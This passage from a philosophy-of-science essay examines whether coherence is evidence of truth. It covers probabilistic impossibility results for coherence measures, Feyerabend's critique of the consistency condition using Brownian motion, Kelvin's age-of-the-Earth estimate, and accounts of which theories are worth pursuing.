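The claims about the churchyard and the berries are more coherent on both measures, but they are five times less likely to be true together. Shogenji noticed this problem himself. He compares medical science, which is coherent but almost certainly contains errors, with the beliefs of someone who holds only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sleep sometimes, and that someone is humming some tune somewhere. Those beliefs are almost unrelated, but they are almost certainly all true.

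Shogenji thought the comparison was unfair, because medical beliefs are individually much riskier. He proposed comparing only sets with the same "total individual strength", the product in the denominator of his formula. More coherent sets are then always more likely to be true, but only because the probability that all the claims are true equals coherence multiplied by strength.

Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, rejects this defence. Holding a factor fixed makes sense if it is separate from the one under study. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug, for example, should give all their patients the same diet. But if they want to know the effect of a whole way of life, including diet, fixing the diet removes part of what they are studying. Strength is likewise part of coherence on Shogenji's measure, so holding strength fixed removes part of coherence. Olsson adds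 that, as Cross had argued, the relevant probabilities are conditional on somebody holding the beliefs, while Shogenji's result concerns unconditional probabilities.

Olsson is right about the measure, but a low joint probability isn't necessarily a fault in a theory. Someone who wanted only to avoid error would give up medical theories and keep to trivial claims, such as that some animals sleep sometimes. Scientists want theories that are informative as well as true, and the more informative a theory is, the more ways it can be false.

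### The impossibility results

Coherence is most impressive when several people independently tell the same story. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described witnesses so unreliable that each one's word is worth little, but whose agreement can make what they say practically certain. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, thinks this is the only kind of case that matters to coherence theories, and he calls it a "propositional fallacy" to test these theories on claims that nobody has reported.

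Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled such cases in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*. Each claim has its own source, such as a witness, a test or an instrument. The sources are independent, which means that each responds only to the fact it reports on and not to the other facts or reports. They are also equally reliable, and their reliability is only partial. A source reports its claim with probability *p* if the claim is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false. Let *x* be *q* divided by *p*, so that *x* is 0 for a source that never reports a falsehood and 1 for a source that might as well toss a coin. If all three of three sources report their claims, the probability that all three claims are true is

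$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}$$

where *a*₀ is the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Each false claim brings in another factor of *x*, because somebody must have reported it by mistake.

Olsson's point about reports makes a large difference to Klein and Warfield's argument. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann, one source reports that a pet called Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety lives on the ground, which is an odd combination. A third source then reports that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that out of 100 pets, one is a penguin, one is a bat, 49 are birds that fly, and 49 are ground-dwelling animals that are not birds. Without any reports, the probability that all the claims are true is 0.01, whether or not the penguin claim is included. If *x* is 0.1, the first two reports raise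 it to only 0.09, while all three raise it to 0.5. The larger story is more coherent and also more probable, because the extra claim came with extra evidence.

The formula also shows that agreement among reports adds no support when each report is worthless by itself. In that case *x* is 1, the denominator adds up to 1, and the probability after the reports is just *a*₀, however well they agree. Michael Huemer proved a result of this kind in 1997. According to Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), philosophers usually conclude that each report must give some support by itself before coherence can add any. This is a further problem for the claim that all justification comes from coherence.

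More surprisingly, coherence can fail as evidence even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. In one example, two stories each make three claims and are equally probable before the reports (*a*₀ = 0.1).

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Story 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The more probable story after the reports depends on how reliable the sources are.

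| *x* | Probability that Story 1 is true | Probability that Story 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.631 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | 0.147 | 0.149 |

Good sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so when *x* is small the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. Story 2 is twice as likely as Story 1 to have exactly one false claim. Poor sources make several mistakes quite often, and the high probability that two of its claims are false then counts against Story 1.

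A measure of coherence depends on how the claims are related, not on who reports them. If a measure ranks Story 1 as more coherent, Story 1 should be more probable whenever everything else is equal, but it isn't at *x* = 0.8. If the measure ranks Story 2 higher, it fails at *x* = 0.2. If it ranks them equally, it fails at both values, because the stories differ in probability even though everything else is equal. So no measure can rank every pair of stories in order of probability. The problem arises only when the stories contain at least three claims. If two stories have two claims each and the same *a*₀, the one with the lower *a*₁ is always more probable.

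Bovens and Hartmann conclude that coherence gives only a partial ordering of stories. They compare how much the reports raise confidence in a story with how much confidence would have risen if every source had reported exactly the same thing. One story is more coherent than another only if it does better by this standard at every level of reliability. BonJour's set about a black raven does better than his set about a brown chair, electrons and Thursday, as it should. Stories 1 and 2 cannot be ranked against each other. When two stories can be ranked, the more coherent one is more likely to be true, if reliability and the initial probability *a*₀ are the same for both.

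Olsson's impossibility proof uses an even simpler case, in which two witnesses report the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. Let *r* be the probability that a witness is reliable and *h* the probability of the claim before the reports. An unreliable witness makes the claim with probability *h*, whether or not it is true. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

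$$\frac{\left(h + r(1-h)\right)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

If *r* is 0.05, a claim with an initial probability of 0.4 ends at 0.46, and one with an initial probability of 0.1 ends at 0.21. If *r* is 0.8, the order reverses, and the first claim ends at 0.988 and the second at 0.995. Unreliable witnesses would rarely both choose the same improbable claim by chance, so agreement on such a claim is strong evidence that the witnesses are reliable. For every claim, there is a less probable one such that the value of *r* determines which of the two ends up more probable. A measure of coherence can depend only on *h* here, so it can avoid ranking some claims wrongly only by giving every claim the same score.

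The two proofs make different assumptions about what must be equal. Bovens and Hartmann's stories start out equally probable. Olsson lets the starting probabilities differ because he thinks they are connected with coherence. Someone who insists on equal starting probabilities can therefore reject his proof, but not the comparison of Stories 1 and 2.

These results rule out a universal measure, but their practical importance is easy to exaggerate. When *x* is 0.8, Story 2 leads by only 0.002. A deeper problem is that coherence may not be evidence in its own right. Shogenji, in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, considers a simple model in which several independent pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis. The hypothesis's final probability depends only on its initial probability and the strength of each piece of evidence, so coherence among the pieces adds nothing. Coherence still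 *appears* to matter because pieces of evidence that strongly support the same hypothesis tend to cohere with each other.

Agreement might instead show that the witnesses are reliable. In Olsson's two-witness case it does, and the evidence is stronger when the claim is less probable. Olsson and Schubert, in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, explored whether coherence might still be useful in this way despite the impossibility results. Greater coherence on Shogenji's measure makes reliability more probable in some restricted cases, but Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no measure has this property in general.

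### From witnesses to theories

The impossibility results concern agreement among reports and have little bearing on whether a theory fits background knowledge. The lamp hypothesis is not an independent report, because the zoologist who proposed it knew about melatonin and designed the hypothesis to fit, much as witnesses who have talked to each other can make their stories match. The match by itself is therefore no reason to believe the hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because there is evidence that light suppresses melatonin in other mammals, and this evidence supports it however the zoologist arrived at her idea.

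Physiology is less in doubt than the lamp hypothesis. Scientists who accept background knowledge B want to know the prior probability of a theory T given B, P(T | B). Klein and Warfield's argument does not count against this use of background knowledge. Adding either the lamp hypothesis or the soil hypothesis to physiology lowers the probability that both physiology and the added hypothesis are true, but the lamp hypothesis lowers it less.

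Shogenji's measure applies to a theory T and its background knowledge B, and it shows why the degree of coherence can mislead. The measure equals P(T | B) divided by P(T), the factor by which background knowledge multiplies the theory's probability. If physiology raises the probability of a wild hypothesis from 0.001 to 0.008, the score is 8. If it raises the probability of a modest one from 0.5 to 0.55, the score is 1.1. A scientist choosing which to believe should prefer the modest hypothesis despite its lower score.

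Bovens and Hartmann extend their model to science, but mainly to internal coherence. They treat a theory as a set of smaller models, each with its own independent evidence. Of two theories, the one whose models cohere better deserves more confidence if three conditions hold: the theories can be ranked by coherence, the evidence for every model is equally strong, and either that evidence is strong or there are many models. Few real theories divide up this way, because the same experiment often bears on several parts of a theory.

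### Pragmatic virtues and surrogates

The objections that apply most directly to fit with background knowledge come from the philosophy of science. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy, which a theory has if everything it implies about observable things is true. A scientist who accepts a theory need not believe more than that. Two theories can agree about everything observable while one of them is simpler or fits better with accepted theories. Van Fraassen considers such advantages merely pragmatic and writes, in a passage Tulodziecki quotes, that they "cannot rationally guide our epistemic attitudes and decisions".

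Van Fraassen has a strong case where no possible observation could separate the rivals, but a weaker one for ordinary hypotheses. Melatonin is unobservable by his standard, because nobody can see a molecule of it unaided, but the time when a dormouse hibernates is observable. Suppose a zoologist believes only physiology's claims about observable things, including the claim that artificial light changes the seasonal habits of many mammals. She still has a reason to expect that lamps will delay hibernation in dormice. She can agree with van Fraassen that this is no reason to believe in melatonin, and still treat the hypothesis's fit with physiology as evidence about what she will observe.

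John Norton gives a different explanation of why virtues seem to be evidence. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that no rule of inductive reasoning holds everywhere, and that an inference is good because of particular facts about its subject. In his view, when scientists appeal to simplicity or explanatory power, they are using a convenient surrogate for the background facts that provide the actual evidential support.

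Norton illustrates the need for such facts by combining a claim from astronomy with an unrelated claim from economics. The combined hypothesis implies the astronomical claim. If astronomers confirm that claim, they confirm one part of the hypothesis, but the economic part remains as doubtful as before. Support can pass from one part of a hypothesis to another only if something connects them. People who appeal to virtues such as explanatory power are often claiming that such a connection exists.

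Norton also objects to the words "virtue" and "value". People may choose their values freely and prize them for their own sake. A criterion for finding true theories, however, is a means to an end, and whether it works depends on what the world is like. Astrologers can give a star sign any meaning they like, but only because none of these meanings predicts anything. Norton blames much of the confusion on Kuhn, who redescribed his criteria as values and never explained how they lead to truth.

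Norton's account works well for the dormice. Someone defending the lamp hypothesis can cite what physiologists know about light and melatonin, and adding that the hypothesis is coherent then gives no further reason to believe it. The account also explains why fit with a mistaken background is worth so little. Copernicus's contemporaries were right that a moving Earth did not fit their physics, but the physics was wrong. Still, coherence can be a useful surrogate for someone who can't list the facts behind it. An experienced zoologist may sense, long before she can explain why, that the soil hypothesis fits nothing she knows, and her impression is some evidence if experience has trained it well.

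Tulodziecki (2025) raises a problem that would remain even if virtues did lead to truth. She argues that scientists in real disputes take the rival theories seriously because all of them have some virtues, whereas defenders of the virtues often imagine a virtuous theory competing with one that has none. For about sixty years of the twentieth century, for example, geologists debated whether the continents move. Supporters of movement could appeal to palaeomagnetism, the study of the magnetism that rocks retain from when they formed. Its findings made sense only if the continents had moved relative to one another. Opponents could appeal to seismology, the theory of glaciation and the principle that geological processes have always run at roughly the same rate. The two theories could not both be true, so at least one false theory cohered with a good deal of accepted science.

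The geologists also disagreed about how much weight each of these connections deserved. Some opponents of continental drift mocked palaeomagnetists as "paleomagicians". Tulodziecki concludes that coherence alone could not settle the dispute. A theory's consistency with a neighbouring field counts for little if the field is new and poorly developed, and for a great deal if scientists have long failed to find any theory consistent with that field. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that coherence was no evidence at all, since the observations were also divided and nobody concludes from this that observations aren't evidence.

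### What coherence may still do

Huemer, whose theorem first challenged coherence theories, later defended them. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he recalls that "I took that to refute the coherence theory", then examines the assumptions behind the proofs. A coherence theorist need not say that coherence *always* adds justification. She can also reject the usual definition of independence, on which the reports are unrelated once the truth or falsity of the claim is fixed. Suppose that two instruments each signal half the time, whether or not the claim is true. If it is true, they always signal together, and if it is false, their signals are unrelated. One signal alone is no evidence for the claim, but a double signal doubles the odds, because it occurs half the time if the claim is true and a quarter of the time if it is false. The reply shows that individually worthless reports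 can combine into useful ones, though only when they are related in a rather special way. Like the original theorem, it is about reports, and it doesn't help to decide how well a theory fits physiology.

Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti's 2005 reply is more useful for theories. They gave up the claim that coherent sets are more probable and asked how evidence for one claim spreads to others. They showed that, on several standard measures of coherence, evidence that confirms one hypothesis also confirms any other that coheres with it strongly enough. In *Ways in which coherence is confirmation conducive*, Moretti takes this as a reason to keep coherence in the philosophy of science even if it does not lead to truth in the usual sense.

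The condition "strongly enough" matters. In the village, eight of the ten dormice in the churchyard eat yew berries, so evidence that a dormouse nests there is normally evidence that it eats them. But suppose someone identifies the animal as one of the two that eat only hazelnuts. This confirms that it nests in the churchyard but refutes the claim that it eats yew berries. The closer two claims come to being true in exactly the same cases, the fewer such exceptions are possible.

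Science has many examples of support that passes between claims in this way. Tulodziecki describes one from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, supported statistical mechanics and, through it, the atomic theory, although on their account the atomic theory alone did not imply Brownian motion. Samir Okasha objected that Laudan and Leplin relied on incompatible principles of confirmation. If evidence always supported any theory that implied it, and this support always passed to everything else the theory implied, then Norton's astronomical finding would support the claim about economics. Dietrich and Moretti avoid this because they allow support to pass only between claims that cohere strongly, and the claims about astronomy and economics don't. Experiments on hamsters can thus support a hypothesis about dormice if the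 two animals respond to light in sufficiently similar ways.

In *Coherence as a Heuristic* (2008), Staffan Angere offered a more modest defence. He proposed judging measures of coherence by how useful they are as rules of thumb when people know only some of the relevant probabilities. A rule of thumb can be useful despite exceptions such as Stories 1 and 2. Someone who knows the reliability of the sources and all the initial probabilities can calculate the answer without one, but scientists hardly ever know so much.

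Hartmann and Trpin tested a similar idea by simulation. They first proposed a new measure, which divides Olsson and Glass's overlap score by the score the claims would have if they were independent. The claims about the churchyard and the berries score about 12.7, and the claims about sex and weight score about 1.2. They then generated random sets of two to seven claims and checked how well coherence separated the sets that were entirely true from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Every measure did better than guessing, and theirs was among the best, but the averages across all the simulations stayed below about 0.72.

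In their simulations, Hartmann and Trpin also paired each claim with a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, so the sets had some connection to reality. They conclude that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when direct evidence is lacking and the claims have support from true evidence. This is a reasonable defence of coherence as a clue, but it doesn't answer the objection about fairy tales, because the simulations exclude them. The simulated claims are also more like separately supported reports than like a new theory that scientists compare with accepted ones.

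A simulation in Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* comes closer to how scientists use their existing beliefs. Simulated scientists try to learn the probabilities in a small world where clouds affect both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. Some learn from all the data they receive, while others reject any batch that would make their beliefs less coherent. Trpin and Justin then measure how far each scientist's final probabilities are from the true ones.

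When random errors corrupted 30 per cent of the observations, the scientists who protected coherence finished closer to the truth, especially if their initial beliefs had been accurate. With only 5 per cent errors and poor initial beliefs, they finished slightly further away. When some of the data came from a biased source, protecting coherence never improved accuracy in the main settings and nearly always reduced it. These scientists sometimes kept the biased data and rejected the good data. Protecting coherence helped mainly by making beliefs harder to change, so a scientist who started close to the truth and ignored all new data would have had the same protection against random errors.

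## The view that preferring coherent theories holds science back

Some philosophers think that a preference for coherent theories helps science resist bad data but also makes it harder for good data to correct its mistakes. The best known of them, Paul Feyerabend, attacked what he called the consistency condition, the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories. He made the argument in 1962 in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* and returned to it in *Against Method*, where he objects that the condition "preserves the older theory, and not the better theory".

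### The consistency condition

Galileo held that bodies falling near the Earth's surface accelerate at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, the rate decreases slightly with height, by about 0.003 per cent at a hundred metres. Nobody in 1687 could have measured the difference, but the two claims contradict each other, so a strict follower of the consistency condition would have had to reject Newton's theory.

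Feyerabend generalises from such cases. Suppose an old theory has passed tests within a certain range and to a certain precision, and a new theory agrees with it that far but contradicts it elsewhere. Every observation that supports the old theory then supports the new one too. Scientists who reject the new theory because of the contradiction are judging it by the untested part of the old one, whose only advantage is that it came first. Feyerabend adds that a general theory usually contradicts some of the narrower laws it replaces, as Newton's did. The consistency condition therefore tends to favour a loose collection of old laws over a single, more coherent theory.

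This is a good argument against favoring a theory because it is older, but it doesn't show that the two theories are equally believable. A theory on which gravity works as Newton said until next Tuesday and then reverses also fits all the evidence for Newton's theory. The argument also mainly concerns conflict between a theory and its predecessor, and applies less to conflict with an established theory in another field.

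Feyerabend also considers a practical defence of the condition. On this defence, inventing rivals to a successful theory takes up time and people, and scientists should collect facts instead, since only facts can show that the theory is wrong. He replies that this assumes the facts relevant to a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it, an assumption he calls the autonomy principle. He thinks some relevant facts are available only when someone considers an alternative, and his main example is Brownian motion.

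### Brownian motion and the second law

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that tiny particles suspended in a fluid never stop jiggling. According to the kinetic theory of heat, the fluid's molecules constantly move and knock the particles about, so the particles draw energy from the fluid's heat. This conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, under which heat in a fluid at a uniform temperature cannot turn into motion unless something else changes.

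Feyerabend asks whether physicists could have discovered this conflict without the kinetic theory. He admits that nobody knows whether they would have seen that the particles mattered to the second law, but he guesses that they would have dismissed the motion as an oddity. He is certain that they could not have proved that the motion refutes the law. To prove it, they would have had to follow a particle's exact path, calculate its energy and the work it did against the fluid's resistance, and show that the fluid had lost a matching amount of heat. No instrument can measure the particle's path or the heat loss precisely enough. Instead, Einstein used the kinetic theory in 1905 to predict how far the particles should drift, and Jean Perrin confirmed his predictions between 1908 and 1911.

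Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, replied that physicists could describe Brownian motion in a way that refutes thermodynamics without needing a rival theory. He relied on experiments that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy began publishing in 1888. Henri Poincaré described them in a 1904 address, printed in English in *Outlook in Mathematical Physics* (1906). Many physicists had assumed that the microscope's lamp caused the motion by warming the fluid and stirring up currents. Gouy found that smaller particles moved more vigorously but that the lighting made no difference. If nothing outside the fluid supplies energy, and energy is conserved, then heat must be turning back into motion as fast as friction turns motion into heat. Poincaré concluded that the second law was "already in danger", a year before Einstein's paper.

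That inference requires none of Feyerabend's impossible measurements. Its weak point is the assumption that nothing outside the fluid supplies energy, because Gouy could exclude only the sources he thought of. Couvalis made this objection in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988), and it is fair, since physicists didn't know about X-rays until 1895. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, add that Gouy already believed in atoms and took his models from the kinetic theory. His results did not persuade physicists who rejected atoms, and small currents in the fluid remained the most popular explanation of the motion.

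The kinetic theory changed this by giving experimenters something they could measure. As Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, explains, they had spent years trying to measure the particles' speed, and their results implied energies about 100,000 times too small. A particle changes direction far too often for anyone to follow its real path. Einstein's theory predicts its displacement instead, the straight-line distance between where it starts and where it ends up. Along any one direction, the typical displacement after a time *t* is

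$$\sqrt{2Dt}$$

where *D* measures how quickly the particles spread through the fluid. Suppose that a particle typically drifts one micrometre in a second. Someone who checks its position every second will calculate a speed of one micrometre per second. Someone who checks every hundredth of a second will find that it typically drifts a tenth of a micrometre between checks, and will calculate a speed ten times higher. The measured speed depends on how often the observer looks, but the displacement over a fixed time doesn't.

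Mayo points out that physicists could have discovered this mistake without atomic theory. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had explained a similar problem with signals in long telegraph cables. The time a signal takes grows with the square of the distance, so its apparent speed depends on the length of the cable. Physicists studying Brownian motion hadn't made the connection, and in practice they needed a rival theory to lead them to measure the right quantity.

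The example therefore supports a weaker claim than Feyerabend's. Physicists could suspect the conflict from experiments and the conservation of energy, and Poincaré told an audience about it before Einstein published. But Einstein's theory gave a numerical prediction that an unknown source of energy would not be expected to match, and this persuaded most of the doubters.

Whether Brownian motion refutes the second law also depends on what counts as a violation. *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton 1998) distinguishes a "straight" violation, in which the entropy of an isolated system falls, from an "embellished" one, in which someone can reliably get work from such falls. Brownian motion is a straight violation. Several physicists designed machines to turn it into an embellished one, for instance by adding a tiny one-way valve for particles. Marian Smoluchowski argued in 1912 that a valve delicate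 enough for a particle to push open would itself move randomly because of heat, and would let as many particles back as it let through. He proposed a weaker law, that no automatic device can keep producing work in this way indefinitely. Physicists gave up the strict law but kept nearly everything that engineers had used it for.

### Novelty as a rival virtue

Feyerabend wanted to show that every methodological rule has limits, and he denied that he was recommending the opposite rule. Helen Longino goes further and treats novelty as a virtue in its own right. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she compares Kuhn's list of values with one she draws from feminist writing about science. Both lists include agreement with observation, but the feminist list has novelty in place of Kuhn's consistency with accepted theories. Novelty favours theories that posit different entities or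 processes, explain things by different principles, or deal with neglected phenomena.

Longino and defenders of coherence agree that consistency with accepted theories is a good guide to truth only if those theories are true. She adds that some accepted theories have hidden the activities of women or treated male dominance as natural. A scientist who requires new theories to agree with them will preserve those assumptions, whether or not she shares them. Longino's example is feminist primatology of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave female primates a much more active role but kept the framework of sociobiology, in which animals compete for their own advantage. According to Donna Haraway and Susan Sperling, two critics she cites, this left the deeper assumptions about human and animal nature unchanged. Longino suggests that other scientists took the work seriously partly because it was so conservative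 about basic theory.

She makes a similar argument about simplicity. Economists often treat a household as a single decision-maker whose interests are those of its head. This leaves the theory with fewer kinds of agent, but it conceals any conflict between husbands and wives over money or work. In *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (1995), she concludes that in some contexts the only reasons for preferring a traditional virtue to an alternative one, or the reverse, are social and political.

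A case from biology supports the claim about hidden assumptions. Textbooks long described fertilisation as something that an active sperm does to a passive egg. On a newer account, which the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik discusses, the egg grows small projections that clasp the sperm and draw it in. Photographs of sea urchins had shown these projections in 1895, but biologists largely ignored them for most of a century. Okruhlik argues that the newer account need not be entirely correct to be useful, because as a rival it makes the old account's assumptions easier to see. In some ways this is a better example for Feyerabend than Brownian motion, since the neglected evidence had already been published.

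Novelty still isn't evidence that a theory is true. The soil hypothesis about the dormice is extremely novel, but that is no reason to believe it. Longino doesn't claim that it would be. She holds that a novel theory must still agree with observation, and that the political effect of a virtue depends on where and when scientists use it. The case for novelty is strongest as advice about what to investigate. If the accepted theories in a field share a questionable assumption, somebody should try to develop a theory without it, and that theory will probably fit the accepted ones badly.

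### Copernicus and the attraction of an unsolved problem

Conflict with accepted theory can also help attract scientists to a new idea. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that this happened in sixteenth-century astronomy. When Copernicus began his work, he had no finished system to prefer to Ptolemy's. His complaint about the old astronomy was that astronomers could make it elegant or accurate but not both. Lichtenstein points out that this complaint alone would not have led Copernicus to a moving Earth. He must also have made two judgments about future work: that further repairs to the old system would probably fail, and that he might do better by starting from a different idea.

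After Copernicus published in 1543, astronomers agreed surprisingly well about the strengths and weaknesses of his system. Many admired him for eliminating the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to regulate a planet's speed. Most also saw that a moving Earth conflicted with Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall because they seek the centre of the universe. They disagreed about what to do next. Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg tried to adapt the new techniques to a system with a stationary Earth. Copernicus had suggested that heavy things fall because the parts of a globe tend to come together, and Kepler developed a related idea. Galileo worked on a theory of motion that would explain why nobody feels the Earth move.

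For Galileo and Kepler, the conflict with physics was a research problem, and solving it required a new physics. Lichtenstein concludes that a theory's explanatory weaknesses can attract scientists by giving them problems to work on. He limits the claim to "otherwise promising approaches", which is important because astronomers ignored most ideas that conflicted with Aristotle. Heliocentrism was worth pursuing because it explained several features of the planets' motions. The astronomers who took up the problem were also trying to remove the inconsistency, so they cared about coherence even though their theory initially lacked it.

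### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Copernicus's opponents relied on a physics that turned out to be wrong almost throughout. In the dispute over the age of the Earth, most of the physics was right, and it still misled people for decades. In 1862 Kelvin set out to calculate how long ago the Earth had solidified. He assumed that it had started as molten rock at about 7,000 °F and had lost heat by conduction ever since. As such a body cools from the outside, the cool outer layer thickens and the temperature rises more gently with depth. The present rise therefore shows how long the cooling has lasted:

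$$t = \frac{T^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

Here *T* is the starting temperature, *G* is the rise in temperature with depth, and *κ* is the rate at which heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took *G* from underground measurements as 1 °F for every 50 feet, and *κ* is about 400 square feet a year. These figures give an age of just under 100 million years. Kelvin's answer was 98 million, and he allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million and favoured the lower end. The accepted age today is about 4,500 million years.

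He also estimated that the sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, because the largest source of energy he knew of was the sun's contraction under gravity. These results were awkward for Charles Darwin, who needed a lot of time for natural selection. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, he had estimated that a single English valley took about 300 million years to erode. He soon withdrew that figure, and in later editions he suggested that conditions on the young Earth had changed faster, and living things with them. Sirtes and Oberheim call such revisions unnecessary. Many geologists also shortened their histories to fit within 100 million years, though some refused when Kelvin asked them to accept a quarter of that.

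Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age mainly because he assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth only by conduction. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed this out in 1895. If hot material can circulate deep down, it keeps bringing heat up to the base of the crust, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. Perry showed that the Earth could then be two or three billion years old. Kelvin's error is usually blamed on his not knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, but this mattered less. In the time he was considering, conduction would have brought heat to the surface from only the outermost hundred kilometres or so, so radioactive heat spread evenly through his solid Earth would have changed the answer very little. The estimate for the sun was wrong because physicists did not yet know about nuclear fusion, which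 releases far more energy than contraction.

Here the demand for coherence with a neighbouring science did harm, because it made good evidence from rocks and fossils look weaker than it was. Yet geologists would have been foolish to ignore physics, and Kelvin had been right to complain that some of them wrote as if they had unlimited time. Perry checked his old teacher's assumptions because geologists and palaeontologists had strong evidence for an older Earth. He too was responding to a lack of coherence, but he looked for the mistake in the physics.

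### Tradition, innovation and the weight of a conflict

Thomas Kuhn thought that critics such as Feyerabend underestimated how much discovery depends on tradition. In a 1959 lecture called "The Essential Tension", he argued that a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Most research extends an accepted theory in detail, and scientists who believe in the theory will work on a difficult problem long enough to find out that the theory can't solve it. Scientists with no firm expectations would rarely notice that a result was surprising. Kuhn called the shared framework of a scientific field its paradigm, and he later wrote, in a line Sirtes and Oberheim quote, that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm".

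Sirtes and Oberheim use Brownian motion against Kuhn, arguing that it became a clear anomaly only once physicists had a second framework. They say that one such case is enough to show that Kuhn's account is incorrect. It is enough to refute the claim that anomalies *always* come from work within a tradition, but it does little to refute the claim that they usually do. The history of Brownian motion also includes a good deal of evidence for Kuhn. According to Mayo, each new explanation that did without molecules prompted new experiments, which over the decades ruled out one outside cause after another. Perrin's results were convincing partly because physicists who wanted to avoid the kinetic theory had already tried so many other explanations.

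Kuhn added that, strictly speaking, the scientific community has to combine tradition and innovation, but individual scientists can specialise in one or the other. In his 1977 paper on theory choice, he described disagreement among scientists as a way for the community to hedge its bets. This removes much of his disagreement with Feyerabend. Most physicists in 1880 could reasonably take the second law for granted as long as a few did not. The two still disagreed about how many dissenters a field needs and how early. Kuhn thought alternatives were useful mainly when a theory was already in trouble, whereas Feyerabend wanted them earlier, because without them the trouble might never appear.

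Larry Laudan's reply, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), is more directly about how much a conflict between theories should matter. He distinguished empirical problems, such as facts that a theory should explain, from conceptual problems, which include contradictions inside a theory and clashes with other well-founded beliefs. A theory can have a conceptual problem without contradicting anything, for example if an established theory makes it implausible, or if it ought to get support from a neighbouring theory and doesn't. Laudan thought scientists should judge a theory's effectiveness by adding up the important empirical problems it solves and subtracting its anomalies and conceptual problems.

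Laudan took coherence seriously, since he regarded a conceptual problem as usually more serious than an anomaly. But conceptual problems vary in seriousness. A contradiction is worse than an implausibility, and a conflict with a well-confirmed theory is worse than a conflict with a doubtful one. A problem that every competing theory shares gives no reason to choose between them. And scientists who find a contradiction between two theories don't have to give up either one at once, since they may not know which is wrong.

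This accounts for the historical cases much better than a ban does. Newton's theory conflicts with Galileo's law, but that counted very little against it, because the theory also explains why the law is so nearly right. Copernicus's conflict with Aristotle's physics counted heavily against his theory at first, but less so as Galileo and others built a physics that could replace Aristotle's. Kelvin's figures and the geologists' evidence counted against each other, and no one could have used a ban on inconsistency to decide which side should give way.

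Feyerabend would still have a serious objection. The weight of a conflict with an accepted theory depends on scientists' confidence in that theory, which may be too high because nobody has developed a rival. Laudan's method can't correct for this by itself. A field therefore has good reason to support some work on theories that contradict even its best-confirmed beliefs, and no rule should forbid such work.

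But Feyerabend's argument doesn't help anyone decide which rival theories to work on, and countless theories contradict the second law of thermodynamics. He was willing to take alternatives from anywhere, including "ancient myths and modern prejudices", but a scientist with one laboratory and three years of funding can pursue only a few. His own best example suggests a more selective policy. The kinetic theory applied ordinary mechanics to molecules, and it had already explained the pressure and diffusion of gases. Ludwig Boltzmann, one of its main developers, spent years trying to derive the second law from it, and his failure to do so without exceptions helped physicists learn how the two conflicted. A physicist in 1870 looking for a rival to classical thermodynamics would have picked the right theory by preferring one that fitted the rest of physics and chemistry.

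## The view that potential coherence makes a theory worth pursuing

By 1870 the kinetic theory had explained several properties of gases, so a physicist could judge it partly by its results. Most theories have no results when someone first decides to work on them. Šešelja and Straßer argue that scientists can still look for potential coherence in such a theory, meaning signs that it could become highly coherent. Their 2014 account responds partly to Larry Laudan's idea that scientists should look at a theory's rate of progress.

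### Why a track record is not enough

Laudan advises scientists to pursue the research tradition that is solving new problems fastest. This makes some sense, because a field that develops quickly keeps producing new questions, and a newcomer can hope to answer the easy ones. But a new theory has no rate of progress yet, so its first supporters need another reason to pursue it.

Even when a theory has a track record, scientists may not know what to conclude from it. Fischer points out that particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. Their rate of progress looks poor over that period but superb over the past century, and Laudan didn't say which period to use. Physicists also can't assume that the recent trend would continue if they built a higher-energy collider.

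A slow rate may also reflect a lack of interest. *Rationally warranted promise* gives the example of general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived. Laudan never treated a high rate as necessary, so the example doesn't refute him, but he has no advice for a physicist considering general relativity in 1940.

In 1976, Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility, shown by how it has dealt with past problems, from its untested fertility, which is its capacity to lead to new research. Fischer objects that McMullin doesn't explain what this capacity consists in or how to detect it.

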